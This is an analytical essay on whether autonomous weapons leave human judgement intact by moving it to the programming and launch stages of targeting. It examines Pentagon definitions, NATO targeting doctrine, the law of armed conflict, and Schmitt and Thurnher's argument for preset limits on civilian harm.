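# Autonomous weapons and the claim that human judgement only moves to an earlier phase of targeting

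## Autonomous weapons, the loop and the steps of an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can find and attack targets without human intervention once a person has switched it on. Suppose a commander launches one at noon to search open country for enemy tanks. It finds nothing until three o'clock, when its sensors detect a shape and a heat pattern that match its stored description of a tank, and it fires. Who decided to strike that tank, and when?

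The commander is the obvious candidate, but at noon the commander did not know this tank existed, and it may have been in a shed two valleys away. The engineers who wrote the stored description had made their choices months earlier and knew even less. By three o'clock the tank was there to be seen, but nobody was looking. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued about cases like this since 2012, and much of the argument is about whether a decision at noon about tanks in general is also a decision about the particular tank at three.

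### Definitions

Much of the debate uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American armed forces, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to apply force to it, so an engagement is one use of force against one particular target. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the original 2012 directive said "human operator" and that the revision dropped "human". The meaning did not change, because the directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person.

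The directive defines selecting as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. The glossary adds that a model of tank is too general to count as a specific group. By this definition, the commander who named a type of vehicle and an area at noon had not yet selected a target, and the weapon selected one at three. If the commander had sent the same hardware against one formation that a scout had just reported, the Pentagon would call it a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that engages only what an operator has selected.

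That line quickly becomes unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article from an American forum on law and security, imagines a drone swarm on its way to a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. The article appeared after a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

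### The loop

A second set of terms describes a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) match Human Rights Watch's three positions to the Pentagon's categories.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way in the field. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but an operator decides whether to engage or abort. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and fires while a person watches and can stop it. One example is the Patriot, which American forces have long used to shoot down incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the engagement or stands by to stop it. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters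 and destroys them, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. This is hard to reconcile with Schmitt and Thurnher's 2013 statement that no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage. The V2U, a much newer example that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly pick out and attack targets with no link to an operator.

The two vocabularies correspond only loosely. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers both the second and third positions, because an operator who can override the weapon does not have to do anything for it to fire. The phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy when the think tank CSIS examined it before the 2023 revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The short reference entry *Warfare* (2026) calls weapons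 with a human on the loop "semi-autonomous", while the Pentagon uses that term only for weapons whose targets an operator has selected.

Even the same weapon can be classified differently. Schmitt and Thurnher list Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, as a human-supervised system. *Warfare* puts it out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's, and treats the difference between the two positions as one of degree. Both describe the equipment accurately, but they differ over how much a person must realistically be able to do for the role to count as supervision. Anduril has marketed the Altius drone with an operator on the loop, so keeping its operator in the loop is partly a choice about how to use it, and a military could choose otherwise.

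### How NATO picks and attacks a target

The launch at noon comes late in a long series of decisions that armed forces call the targeting process. NATO's version has six phases. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, examined the 2008 edition of the doctrine with autonomous weapons in mind. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, examined the same process after talking to more than fifty practitioners, including targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders, so her account also shows where practice does not fit the doctrine easily.

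The first step is political. The North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, sets the goals of a campaign and approves "target sets", which are broad categories such as ground forces, military supplies or electric power. It passes both to the joint force commander, who runs the campaign.

In phase 1 the commander turns the political goals into military ones, and the staff turn those into concrete tasks and effects. For the tank mission, this is when somebody decides that the enemy's armour in a certain region has to be destroyed rather than delayed or bypassed. Ekelhof reports that the guidance from above can be vague, which then causes trouble at every level below.

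In phase 2, staff develop the targets. They study how the enemy's forces and installations depend on one another, check the intelligence behind each candidate, and test it against the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). This can take months. Targeting an oil refinery, in Ekelhof's example, requires someone who knows refineries, because a strike on the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and damages the plant beyond repair. With legal and political advisers present, the commander then approves, rejects or suspends each proposed target, and the approved targets go on a ranked list.

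Phase 3 matches weapons to targets. Planners work out which weapon would produce the desired effect and how many they would need, and they estimate the collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and civilian property. An autonomous weapon would be one option among several, and planners who doubted that it could meet the legal standards in that setting would reject it. In phase 4 the commander chooses, assigns targets and weapons to particular units, and passes on any restrictions from the earlier phases.

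The unit then does much of this again in phase 5, at closer range. It looks at how civilians move through the area, whether to attack by day or by night, from which direction, and where fragments would fly. Its commander approves the mission and the unit carries it out. Both the noon launch and the three o'clock strike belong to this phase. Roorda discusses a weapon very like the one in the opening case, and for him the launch is the point of no return, the last moment at which people can influence what happens. In phase 6 staff assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and the results feed back into phase 1. (The order is tidier on paper. Phases overlap, and staff go back and forth between them.)

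The distinction between planned attacks and attacks on targets that turn up applies across these phases. In deliberate targeting, staff have already worked through a specific target, such as a particular vehicle at a particular location, and either schedule the attack or hold it ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that belong to an approved category but that nobody has yet examined individually, sometimes because nobody knew they existed. When one appears, Roorda explains, the force must collect further data on it, and an officer with the necessary authority must approve the engagement.

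The tank at three o'clock looks like a dynamic target because its category has been approved but the individual vehicle was unknown. A pilot who came across it would ordinarily report it and wait for a go-ahead. The autonomous weapon instead compares it with a stored description and fires.

A ship or base defending itself against an incoming missile has little time to plan and does not go through this elaborate targeting process. Ekelhof therefore leaves systems such as the Patriot and Iron Dome out of her analysis. For the same reason, we can learn little about the noon launch from the long service record of those weapons.

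### The rules on attacks

The five rules of the law of armed conflict that matter most here appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, though Schmitt and Thurnher regard most of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Applying some of the five rules is mainly a matter of establishing facts, but others also require somebody to weigh things that have no common unit.

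Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets and never at civilians or civilian objects. Applying it is mostly a matter of recognition, which is easy for a tank in open country. It is harder when an object's status depends on how it is used. A farmhouse, for example, becomes a lawful target if its military use contributes effectively to the enemy's action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Someone then has to interpret what they see, but the question is still largely factual.

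Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Applying this rule clearly requires a value judgement. In NATO's procedure, software helps staff estimate the collateral damage, and the commander then judges whether that much harm is too much for the target. The commander still has to make that judgement even if the estimate improves.

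Under the rule on precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Much of this is measurement, but deciding what is "feasible" also requires a value judgement about how much delay, expense or danger to the attacker's own troops a further check is worth.

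Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, not only at the moment of attack. The duty has no numerical threshold. Deciding how much care is enough at a given time is a value judgement, based on whatever the force can find out about the civilians nearby.

Under the rule on doubt, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian, or whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose, must presume that the person is a civilian or that the object is not serving a military purpose. A sensor can supply a probability, but deciding how much doubt should prevent an attack is a value judgement, because it weighs the risk of killing a civilian against the risk of letting an enemy go. Allies disagree about whether the rule binds them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) includes the presumption for objects, but the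 United States entered a formal reservation against it, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption for persons or objects and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows.

### The report that started the dispute

In November 2012, the month the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards and would also weaken non-legal safeguards, and it called on governments to ban them. Its legal argument was that such a weapon could not sense or interpret the difference between a soldier and a civilian, and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the psychological processes in human judgement that proportionality requires.

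Schmitt and Thurnher, both of the US Naval War College, credit the report with starting the debate over whether it is lawful to take people out of the loop. They answered the report within months, arguing among other things that people still make the required judgements when they program the weapon and send it out. Others have defended versions of this argument. Their shared claim, called the earlier-phase claim here, is that people still make the judgements the law requires when a weapon is autonomous, but make them earlier.

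## Why defenders who judge weapons by results appeal to a human decision

Many people who say that a human still decides also defend autonomous weapons by arguing that the weapons may kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The two defences often appear in the same article, but it is not obvious why anyone would need both. If the weapon launched at noon spares more civilians than a tank crew would, why should it matter whether anybody decided to attack the tank at three o'clock?

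### Two meanings of "instrumentalist"

The label "instrumentalist" comes from *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), a talk that the Israeli lawyer Lieblich gave to a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva. He uses it as another word for consequentialist. An instrumentalist judges autonomous weapons by how they affect the interests that the law of armed conflict protects, above all civilian lives. If the effects are good, an instrumentalist sees no reason to ban the weapons and some reason to encourage them.

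The same word can also describe a belief about tools, called the tool view here. On this view a tool does nothing by itself, so whoever uses it is the one acting. Schmitt's first reply to Human Rights Watch, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), opens with Seneca's line that a sword is never a killer but "a tool in the killer's hands". In their joint article, Schmitt and Thurnher approvingly quote a similar comparison by the legal scholar Vik Kanwar, who says a sophisticated weapon extends human action as a knife extends the reach of a hand. The main difference, Kanwar adds, is that more time and distance separate the action from its result. If this view is right, the earlier-phase claim needs little further argument, because launching a weapon at noon and killing with it at three are a single human act.

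A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill a civilian deliberately, whatever good would come of it, does not judge by results but can still agree that the sword is blameless. Someone who regards the tank-hunting weapon as a real decision-maker can still want armies to use it because it makes fewer mistakes, just as people choose a surgeon by results without thinking of the surgeon as a tool.

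Schmitt's reply draws on both views, which are hard to reconcile. He suggests that an autonomous weapon might spare civilians in several ways, including that it could make better decisions than a human in very dangerous surroundings. This credits the weapon with making decisions, which a mere tool such as a sword does not do.

### The argument from better results

The argument starts from how badly people perform in combat. Schmitt and Thurnher give two examples. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close pass by two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. According to Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban*, human misidentification caused nearly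 half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, and friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War.

Defenders also blame emotion for suffering in war. Human Rights Watch had argued that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians and that robots would lack it. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that unchecked emotion led to horrendous suffering in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that much of that law exists to contain soldiers' fear, anger and vengefulness, which makes it odd to object to a weapon because it has no feelings. Some critics accept this low opinion of people in war. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller's later critique of human-centred arguments, credits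 him with taking people as they are, "cognitively and morally flawed".

This first premise is strong for mistakes but much weaker for atrocities, because removing anger from the moment of firing does not remove the anger or cold calculation of whoever gives the orders. The killing in Rwanda was organised, and a leader who wants a massacre could order one from machines that never refuse. Human Rights Watch had raised this worry about dictators.

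The second premise is that machines could do better. Trabucco and Heller report six reasons from the roboticist Ron Arkin:

- A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and gather information even if the enemy destroys it meanwhile.
- Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes.
- It does not hate, panic or tire.
- It does not bend new information to fit what it expected to see, as the *Vincennes* crew may have done.
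- It combines data from more sources, and faster.
- It can report crimes by the soldiers it serves with.

Anderson and colleagues add that speed can protect civilians, since a shorter interval between identifying a target and striking it leaves less time for someone to walk into the blast. They cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's piloted aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit mobile vehicles accurately in towns and the alliance asked the United States for armed drones. But people flew those drones remotely, so the example supports using faster weapons that can stay longer over a target, but not removing the operator. The speed argument is also hard to apply to the noon launch, because the weapon shortens the time between detecting the tank and hitting it, but three hours have passed since the last human decision.

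*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025, makes a narrower case. It argues that when regular armies fight, much of the effort goes into destroying equipment, where telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is largely object recognition. The article adds that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and recognise a soldier who lays down arms and raises his hands. It calls autonomous weapons a further step on a "long and fitful road" to less brutal war. It accepts that a weapon built to hunt tanks might fire at civilian construction vehicles, but argues that this could make a particular use of the weapon unlawful, not the weapon itself, because the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons.

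Until someone systematically compares machines with soldiers, the second premise is a reasonable expectation about some kinds of fighting and little more than a hope about others. Schmitt conceded in 2013 that nobody could yet say with authority that the weapons would be less harmful than human-operated ones, though nobody could rule it out either. Trabucco and Heller, writing after both sides in Ukraine had reportedly fielded drones with autonomous functions, still found no such comparison. They propose dividing each legal rule into separate tasks and comparing machines and soldiers on each. In one of their scenarios, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before, and the soldier or machine has to recognise that they are not fighters with rifles digging a position.

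The last step in the argument is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, which Schmitt and Thurnher derive from the rule on precautions. Suppose an attack on a command post would kill four civilians if a piloted aircraft carried it out and one if an autonomous weapon did, and suppose four deaths would not be excessive for that target. An attacker who has both must use the autonomous weapon if it would do the military job equally well. If a ban takes that weapon away, the attacker may lawfully send the aircraft, and three more civilians die. Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines ever comply with the law better than soldiers do, a ban would mean preferring "more death to less death" simply because humans were doing the killing.

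Schmitt and Thurnher stress that the rule also already forbids using an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians without reducing the chance of success or seriously endangering its operator. They take this as a reason to think a ban would be unnecessary as well as harmful.

The command post example assumes that the three lives depend on autonomy. Schmitt and Thurnher name three possible advantages: non-lethal arms that the available manned systems lack, more precise sensors, and better decisions. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop anyone from fitting the same arms and sensors to a remotely flown aircraft. It would remove only the better decisions and the ability to operate where the enemy jams the radio link or the fighting is too fast for people. Defenders have to demonstrate those losses, which may be large.

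The example also counts deaths per attack, but the total is what matters to civilians. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths in each attack and its owner launched three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a state with autonomous weapons might be too willing to use force, because it would see less risk to its own soldiers and to civilians. They answer that missiles and artillery raise the same concern and nobody considers those inherently illegal. That is a fair point about legality, but it does not help an argument that rests on the number of deaths.

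Some instrumentalists, who judge weapons by their results, oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the results to be bad. Trabucco and Heller give the roboticist Noel Sharkey as the leading example. He argued that sensors can pick out a human being and not much else, that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that machines lack common sense on the battlefield. If *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is right about uniforms and surrender, his point about sensors is out of date, but programmers would still lack a definition of a civilian that they could code.

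Lieblich thinks that instrumentalists on the two sides can argue like this forever, since a defender can always imagine a better machine and each side has its own examples from human nature. This seems too pessimistic about any particular weapon, because an army can test it. But Lieblich is right about the question of principle, since testing existing weapons cannot settle whether we should accept one that passes every test.

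### What the human decision is for

Schmitt and Thurnher appeal to a human decision as well as to results, although a defender confident of the results could rely on those alone. The most direct reason is legal. They accept that, for the foreseeable future, machines will probably be unable to make the value judgements the law requires. If a weapon cannot make those judgements, a person has to, even if the weapon's safety record is excellent.

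The human decision also gives investigators someone to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch had asked who would answer for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon, which Schmitt called a very reasonable question. He answered that a person can be responsible for what the weapon does without controlling the particular engagement, because somebody programmed it and somebody sent it out. The United Kingdom took a similar position at the 2016 Geneva meeting, where it suggested that the commander who deploys the weapon would be responsible, according to the *CCW Report*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The lawyer Neha Jain told the same meeting that criminal law requires control at the time of the act, which complicates this view, but without any human decision there would be no one who might be held responsible.

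Many people also feel that machines should not decide to kill people at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross subtitled *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement to that meeting, *Decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility*. Trabucco and Heller cite polls across 26 countries in which more than 60 per cent of people opposed the weapons. Evidence of good results does not answer this feeling, since someone can believe every figure and still be appalled. Defenders can answer it with the earlier-phase claim, by agreeing that only humans should decide and saying that humans do. This may partly explain why human control became a watchword "across the opinion spectrum", as Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

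Good results cannot show that the commander, and not the weapon, chose the tank as a target. The tool view is meant to show this by comparing the weapon to a sword, so a defender who also judges weapons by results relies on the tool view for that claim.

### Whether the two defences fit together

Suppose the tank-hunting weapon has a better record than any human crew. A commander launches it after considering the terrain, the civilians who might be there and the weapon's settings. The next day, a scheduling program launches the same weapon over the same ground, with the same settings and the same results. Somebody who judges only by results has no reason to prefer the commander's launch, and so no reason to require a commander.

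Trabucco and Heller come close to accepting this. They treat whether machines or soldiers comply better with the law as an empirical question, and say that insisting on human killers would "hardly be 'ethical'" if it meant more deaths. Anderson and colleagues are not far from accepting it either. They write that once someone activates a fully autonomous weapon, the human role is "vanishingly small", and that acceptance of such technology depends largely on whether it works and how well.

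A defender who objects to Tuesday's launch has to say that human judgement is required whatever the results. This defender would then have to reject Tuesday's arrangement because no human had decided, even if it killed fewer civilians than any arrangement with a commander in it. The charge of preferring more death to less therefore applies to the defender too.

The best reply is that the law requires both a reasonable human judgement and an acceptable outcome, as the attacker could reasonably expect it, and that neither makes up for the lack of the other. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that proportionality depends on the harm expected before an attack. A commander who reasonably expects five incidental deaths, where five would not be excessive, has not broken the rule if fifteen people unpredictably die. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends a weapon into a crowded district without any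 thought has not complied with the law just because the streets happened to be empty. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* relies on the same idea when it cites the Rendulic Rule, from the war crimes trial known as the Hostages Case. Under that rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

This removes the contradiction. Defenders address the argument from results to governments deciding whether to ban the weapons, while their appeal to a human decision concerns whether a particular launch is lawful. But defenders who reply this way can no longer rely on the weapon's record alone. They also have to show that the judgement at noon is the kind the law requires.

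The reply also leaves open why the law should require a human. Schmitt and Thurnher say that humans will make these determinations "absent dramatic improvements in artificial intelligence", a qualification that matters much more in 2026 than it did in 2013. This suggests that the human is there only because machines are not yet good enough. If so, a sufficiently capable machine would make Tuesday's launch acceptable.

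An instrumentalist could give a firmer reason by judging general rules by their results, rather than single attacks. Armies that always require a person to weigh an attack might spare more civilians over the years than armies that rely on a machine's good record instead, even if the machine alone would have done better in some attacks. Lieblich uses a version of this argument. He gives two grounds for the duty to decide each case on its circumstances. One is respect for the person who may be killed, which casualty counts cannot measure. The other is the quality of decisions in the long run, and he notes that a good result in one case is no evidence against this second ground.

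This would let an instrumentalist hold both defences consistently. But the instrumentalist would then also have to use long-run results to decide when the person should judge. Lieblich's reason for expecting better decisions is that people cannot foresee complicated situations well enough to fix their response in advance, which counts against relying on the judgement made at noon.

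## Schmitt and Thurnher: human judgement at programming and at launch

Schmitt and Thurnher defend relying on the noon judgement in a short passage of *Out of the Loop* on what they call subjectivity. They were replying to scholars who thought that a machine's inability to make value judgements settled the legal question. Markus Wagner had concluded that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons so rarely that the weapons would be useless. Jonathan Herbach had suggested that keeping humans in the loop might be the only way to obey the rules. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that the machines cannot make these judgements but deny that this makes the weapons unlawful. They argue that people still make the judgements, and that "what may differ is the phase in the targeting process" in which they do so.

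### The argument in five steps

Their term "subjective determination" means a judgement that the law requires and that nobody can read off from data, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. The argument runs as follows:

1. The law of armed conflict requires subjective determinations about proportionality, precautions and doubt.
2. For the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons are unlikely to be able to make them.
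3. People will make them instead, when they program the weapon and when they order it into battle.
4. The law accepts determinations from those earlier points, as long as the decision to use the weapon was reasonable.
5. The weapons are therefore not unlawful merely because they cannot make the determinations themselves.

Critics accept that the law requires such judgements, and their own case depends on it. The claim about what machines can do is more likely to go out of date, and Schmitt and Thurnher allow for this in a proviso about advances in artificial intelligence. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the judgements it requires. But the works he cites for this date from 2016 to 2024, and AI has improved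 a great deal since. He also argues that a deployed weapon has far less processing capacity than a headquarters, and this reason may hold for longer.

Their conclusion that the weapons are lawful would still hold if machines learned to make these judgements, because nobody could then call the weapons unlawful for lacking that ability.

Schmitt and Thurnher write in their conclusion that people may sometimes have to make the subjective decisions earlier than they traditionally have, but that this does not make the decisions unlawful. Their test is whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was reasonable. Much of the later dispute concerns this claim about timing. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), for example, reply in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that discretion exercised in advance is not the discretion the law demands.

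### From development to the order into battle

If nobody can change a weapon's settings later, people make the first judgements during its development. They consider the situations it may face, decide how much risk to civilians is too much, and assign numbers to things software can assess. For the tank-hunting weapon, they might set a limit on civilian deaths per tank and a minimum confidence that the object is a tank. If the settings are adjustable, staff can also change them before launch to suit the circumstances, or remotely while the weapon is searching.

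Then the commander, or another authorised officer, orders the weapon into battle. Schmitt and Thurnher call this the "decisive juncture". The commander has to understand the weapon's range and blast radius, as with any weapon, but also the values that other people have built into it. Ideally the commander could raise or lower those values. Otherwise the commander must decide whether the weapon, with the values it has, will behave lawfully in this place. Anyone reviewing the decision afterwards would ask how many features of the surroundings the weapon could assess, how accurately it could assess them, how fast the situation was changing and whether the limits suited that situation.

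The launch is decisive because the numbers can only be judged for a particular place and time. A limit that developers chose with desert fighting in mind may be indefensible outside a town, and the developers cannot know where a commander will send the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore reject the idea that designers could be answerable for war crimes committed with a weapon, unless they designed it to commit them. This leaves a great deal of responsibility to a commander who may be relying on numbers that strangers chose years before. The commander's task is harder still if the weapon learns what its targets look like. Sari points out that if such a weapon changes its own target descriptions or thresholds, it becomes less clear whether it is applying a human classification or making a new one.

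Thurnher (2012) had made the argument more tentatively in *No One at the Controls*. Critics had said that a robot could not weigh proportionality as a whole. He replied that the commander's judgement, expressed in orders about acceptable civilian harm, "may be sufficient" to cover that. He also doubted that the law required a judgement of the whole. The joint article says more confidently that humans will be making these determinations.

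### Shut-down criteria

When the weapon finds the tank at three o'clock, it must estimate the harm to civilians and compare the estimate with its limit. Armed forces already make such estimates using a procedure that considers the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that civilians are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why a machine could not do something similar, since the procedure uses objective data and scientific algorithms. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the weapon breaks off the attack or requests guidance from an operator. They therefore describe the machine's own decisions as setting "shut-down criteria", which do not replace the human judgements the law requires.

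Schmitt and Thurnher compare these criteria to rules of engagement rather than to legal tests. Suppose a force forbids its pilots to bomb within 500 metres of a school, even where the law would allow it. A pilot who calls off an attack because the target is 400 metres from a school is obeying an order without judging proportionality. The tank-hunting weapon is likewise only following an order when it holds fire. They expect commanders to make such orders stricter than the law requires, if only because no human is in the loop.

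The comparison works well when the weapon holds fire but less well when it attacks. A pilot must still apply the law to any strike the rules of engagement permit. A strike 600 metres from the school might comply with the order and still be plainly disproportionate, in which case the pilot would have to refuse. The weapon has no such second test. It fires if the object matches its description of a tank and the estimated harm is within the limit, so the same limit determines both when it holds fire and when it attacks.

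Having the weapon request guidance has the same weakness. In his 2012 article, Thurnher wanted the machine to obtain human approval before exceeding its limit, and he warned that this would not work if the operator were a rubber stamp. The operator would need a clear picture of what the machine was facing. But under such a rule the weapon would never have to request approval for a strike within its limit, even if the strike was a bad idea.

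### One civilian per tank

Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a limit of one civilian death per tank, which they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Suppose the commander launches the weapon at noon with that limit, and at three it finds a tank. It fires if it estimates that the attack would kill one civilian or none, and holds fire if the estimate is two. On Schmitt and Thurnher's account, a human had already made the judgement in all three cases by deciding how many deaths to accept for a tank, and the machine only had to count the civilians at risk.

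They think the commander needs a number that a reasonable commander could choose, and that nobody has to prove that the correct number is one. They cite the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, which says that proportionality leaves a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and is above all a matter of common sense and good faith.

The number also has to cover more than deaths, because proportionality counts injuries and damage to civilian property too. The philosopher Zając (2023) remarks that it would seem insane to say that making seven families homeless to save one life is acceptable but making eight homeless is not. A weapon programmed to weigh houses as well as lives needs cut-offs of this kind. Programmers would have to make them more precise than human judgement is, although this matters less if they set every cut-off well on the cautious side.

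Zając nevertheless defends preset limits. He divides a proportionality judgement into three parts: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that software can do the first, and that the other two are sometimes just as valid when people do them hours or even days before a strike. For conventional wars of attrition he proposes a "price tag", an acceptable level of civilian harm that people assign in advance to each kind of military hardware. He points out that soldiers' reasoning in the middle of a fight is not much richer. They destroy a tank because it might kill them, or because their side will win if it loses fewer tanks than the enemy.

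This is a fair point about what soldiers usually know, so the noon judgement may lose less than critics suppose. But a crew would at least know whether the tank was shooting at anyone. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves say that destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing effectively on friendly forces, and assigning all tanks a single value ignores that difference.

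Now suppose the weapon carries ten missiles and meets ten tanks during the afternoon, each with one civilian beside it. Every strike is within the limit, so the weapon carries out all ten and kills ten civilians. Ten deaths for ten tanks may or may not be excessive. We cannot tell by checking each tank separately, because the value of destroying one depends on what happens to the others. If the enemy unit can no longer fight after losing six, the last four strikes bring little military advantage and still kill four people.

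Schmitt and Thurnher recognise this dependence when it favours attacking. They would let a weapon raise its limit when it finds a concentration of tanks, because tanks are more dangerous together than alone. By the same reasoning, the limit should fall as the weapon destroys the concentration, but they do not say so.

A commander can judge the total at noon. Ten missiles with a limit of one civilian death each allow up to ten deaths, and a commander who reasonably finds ten deaths acceptable for attacking this enemy unit has judged the whole mission. But if the commander considers only a single tank, nobody judges the total, either then or later. Zając quotes the Red Cross commentary's statement that a concerted attack in numerous places "can only be judged in its entirety", and concludes that such judgements belong to senior commanders, who understand what the whole attack is for.

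One solution would be to cap civilian deaths for the mission as well as for each tank. The article leaves room for this by mentioning limits for "particular target sets or situations", although its only figure is per tank. But under a simple cap, the weapon would use up its allowance on whichever tanks it encountered first. With a cap of five, it would destroy the first five tanks and spare the sixth, even if the sixth was the one shelling a friendly position.

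A limit on civilian deaths can also become wrong because the military situation changes. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians. It brings a greater military advantage early in a conflict than when enemy forces are in disarray and near defeat. Similarly, suppose staff set the limit of one civilian death per tank during a week of heavy fighting, and the enemy's front collapses between noon and three. Destroying one more tank now brings almost no advantage, so a death that would have been acceptable at noon is excessive. The weapon still fires because its sensors detect the same shape and heat, with one person nearby.

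### Conservative limits, adjustable limits and not launching

Schmitt and Thurnher recognize that military advantage depends on context, and they conclude that the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable. In his earlier reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt had required the limit to be both very conservative and adjustable by people.

The most conservative limit is zero, which solves both problems with the tank example. Ten strikes at zero still allow no deaths in total, and zero is not too high however close the enemy is to defeat. Sari discusses a similar rule, under which the weapon breaks off its attack as soon as it detects a risk to civilians or their property. He thinks this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and notes that avoiding all damage to civilian property is harder than avoiding harm to people. Zając is more optimistic. He thinks weapons restricted to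 negligible civilian harm could still do almost all aerial fighting, most naval fighting and some fighting on land, in places such as deserts and polar regions. If he is right, armed forces could use autonomous weapons widely with very little for anyone to weigh, so it would matter much less whether people did the weighing early or late.

Adjustable limits keep the weapon useful in more places. Staff can set the limit before launch to suit the current stage of the war, and change it by radio if the situation changes. Zając says operators might not be able to use the radio link to control the weapon remotely, because the enemy or a lack of bandwidth might restrict it to small amounts of data. In that case the weapon could send its estimate of civilian harm to the commander, who would then make the proportionality judgement. This is a good solution where it works, but it puts a human back in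 the loop.

Schmitt and Thurnher also expect weapons that adjust their own limits according to rules that people have written. The limit might depend on whether a tank is heading towards the front or away from it. A rule that lowered the limit to zero for tanks heading away would solve the problem of the collapsing front for tanks in retreat. But such rules work only for changes that somebody anticipated, and a tank driving away from the front may be on its way to attack somewhere else.

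Schmitt and Thurnher say that the commander would simply not use the weapon if the limit is not adjustable and the stage of the war does not justify any civilian deaths for a tank. This is clearly right about what the commander knows at noon, but it does not help if the situation changes later, for example if the front collapses at two.

### Preset thresholds for doubt

The weapon also has to establish that the object is a tank, and Schmitt and Thurnher again propose a number that people choose beforehand. They argue that the law prohibits an attack when doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hesitate, not whenever there is the slightest doubt. How much doubt that takes depends on the importance of the target, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the likelihood of another chance to attack.

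A machine could compute the probability that a target is lawful. The probability would drop sharply if its sensors suggest that a person is the size of a child, and rise if the person is carrying or firing a weapon. Somebody still has to choose the threshold below which the weapon will not attack. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that this would be very difficult, and they treat it much like the limit on civilian harm. If the threshold is fixed, a commander may use the weapon only where that threshold is reasonable, which might mean only on an active battlefield. If it is adjustable, operators could raise it when, for example, they receive reports of displaced civilians in the area. A weapon might also use a lower threshold for vehicles approaching friendly forces than for vehicles moving away.

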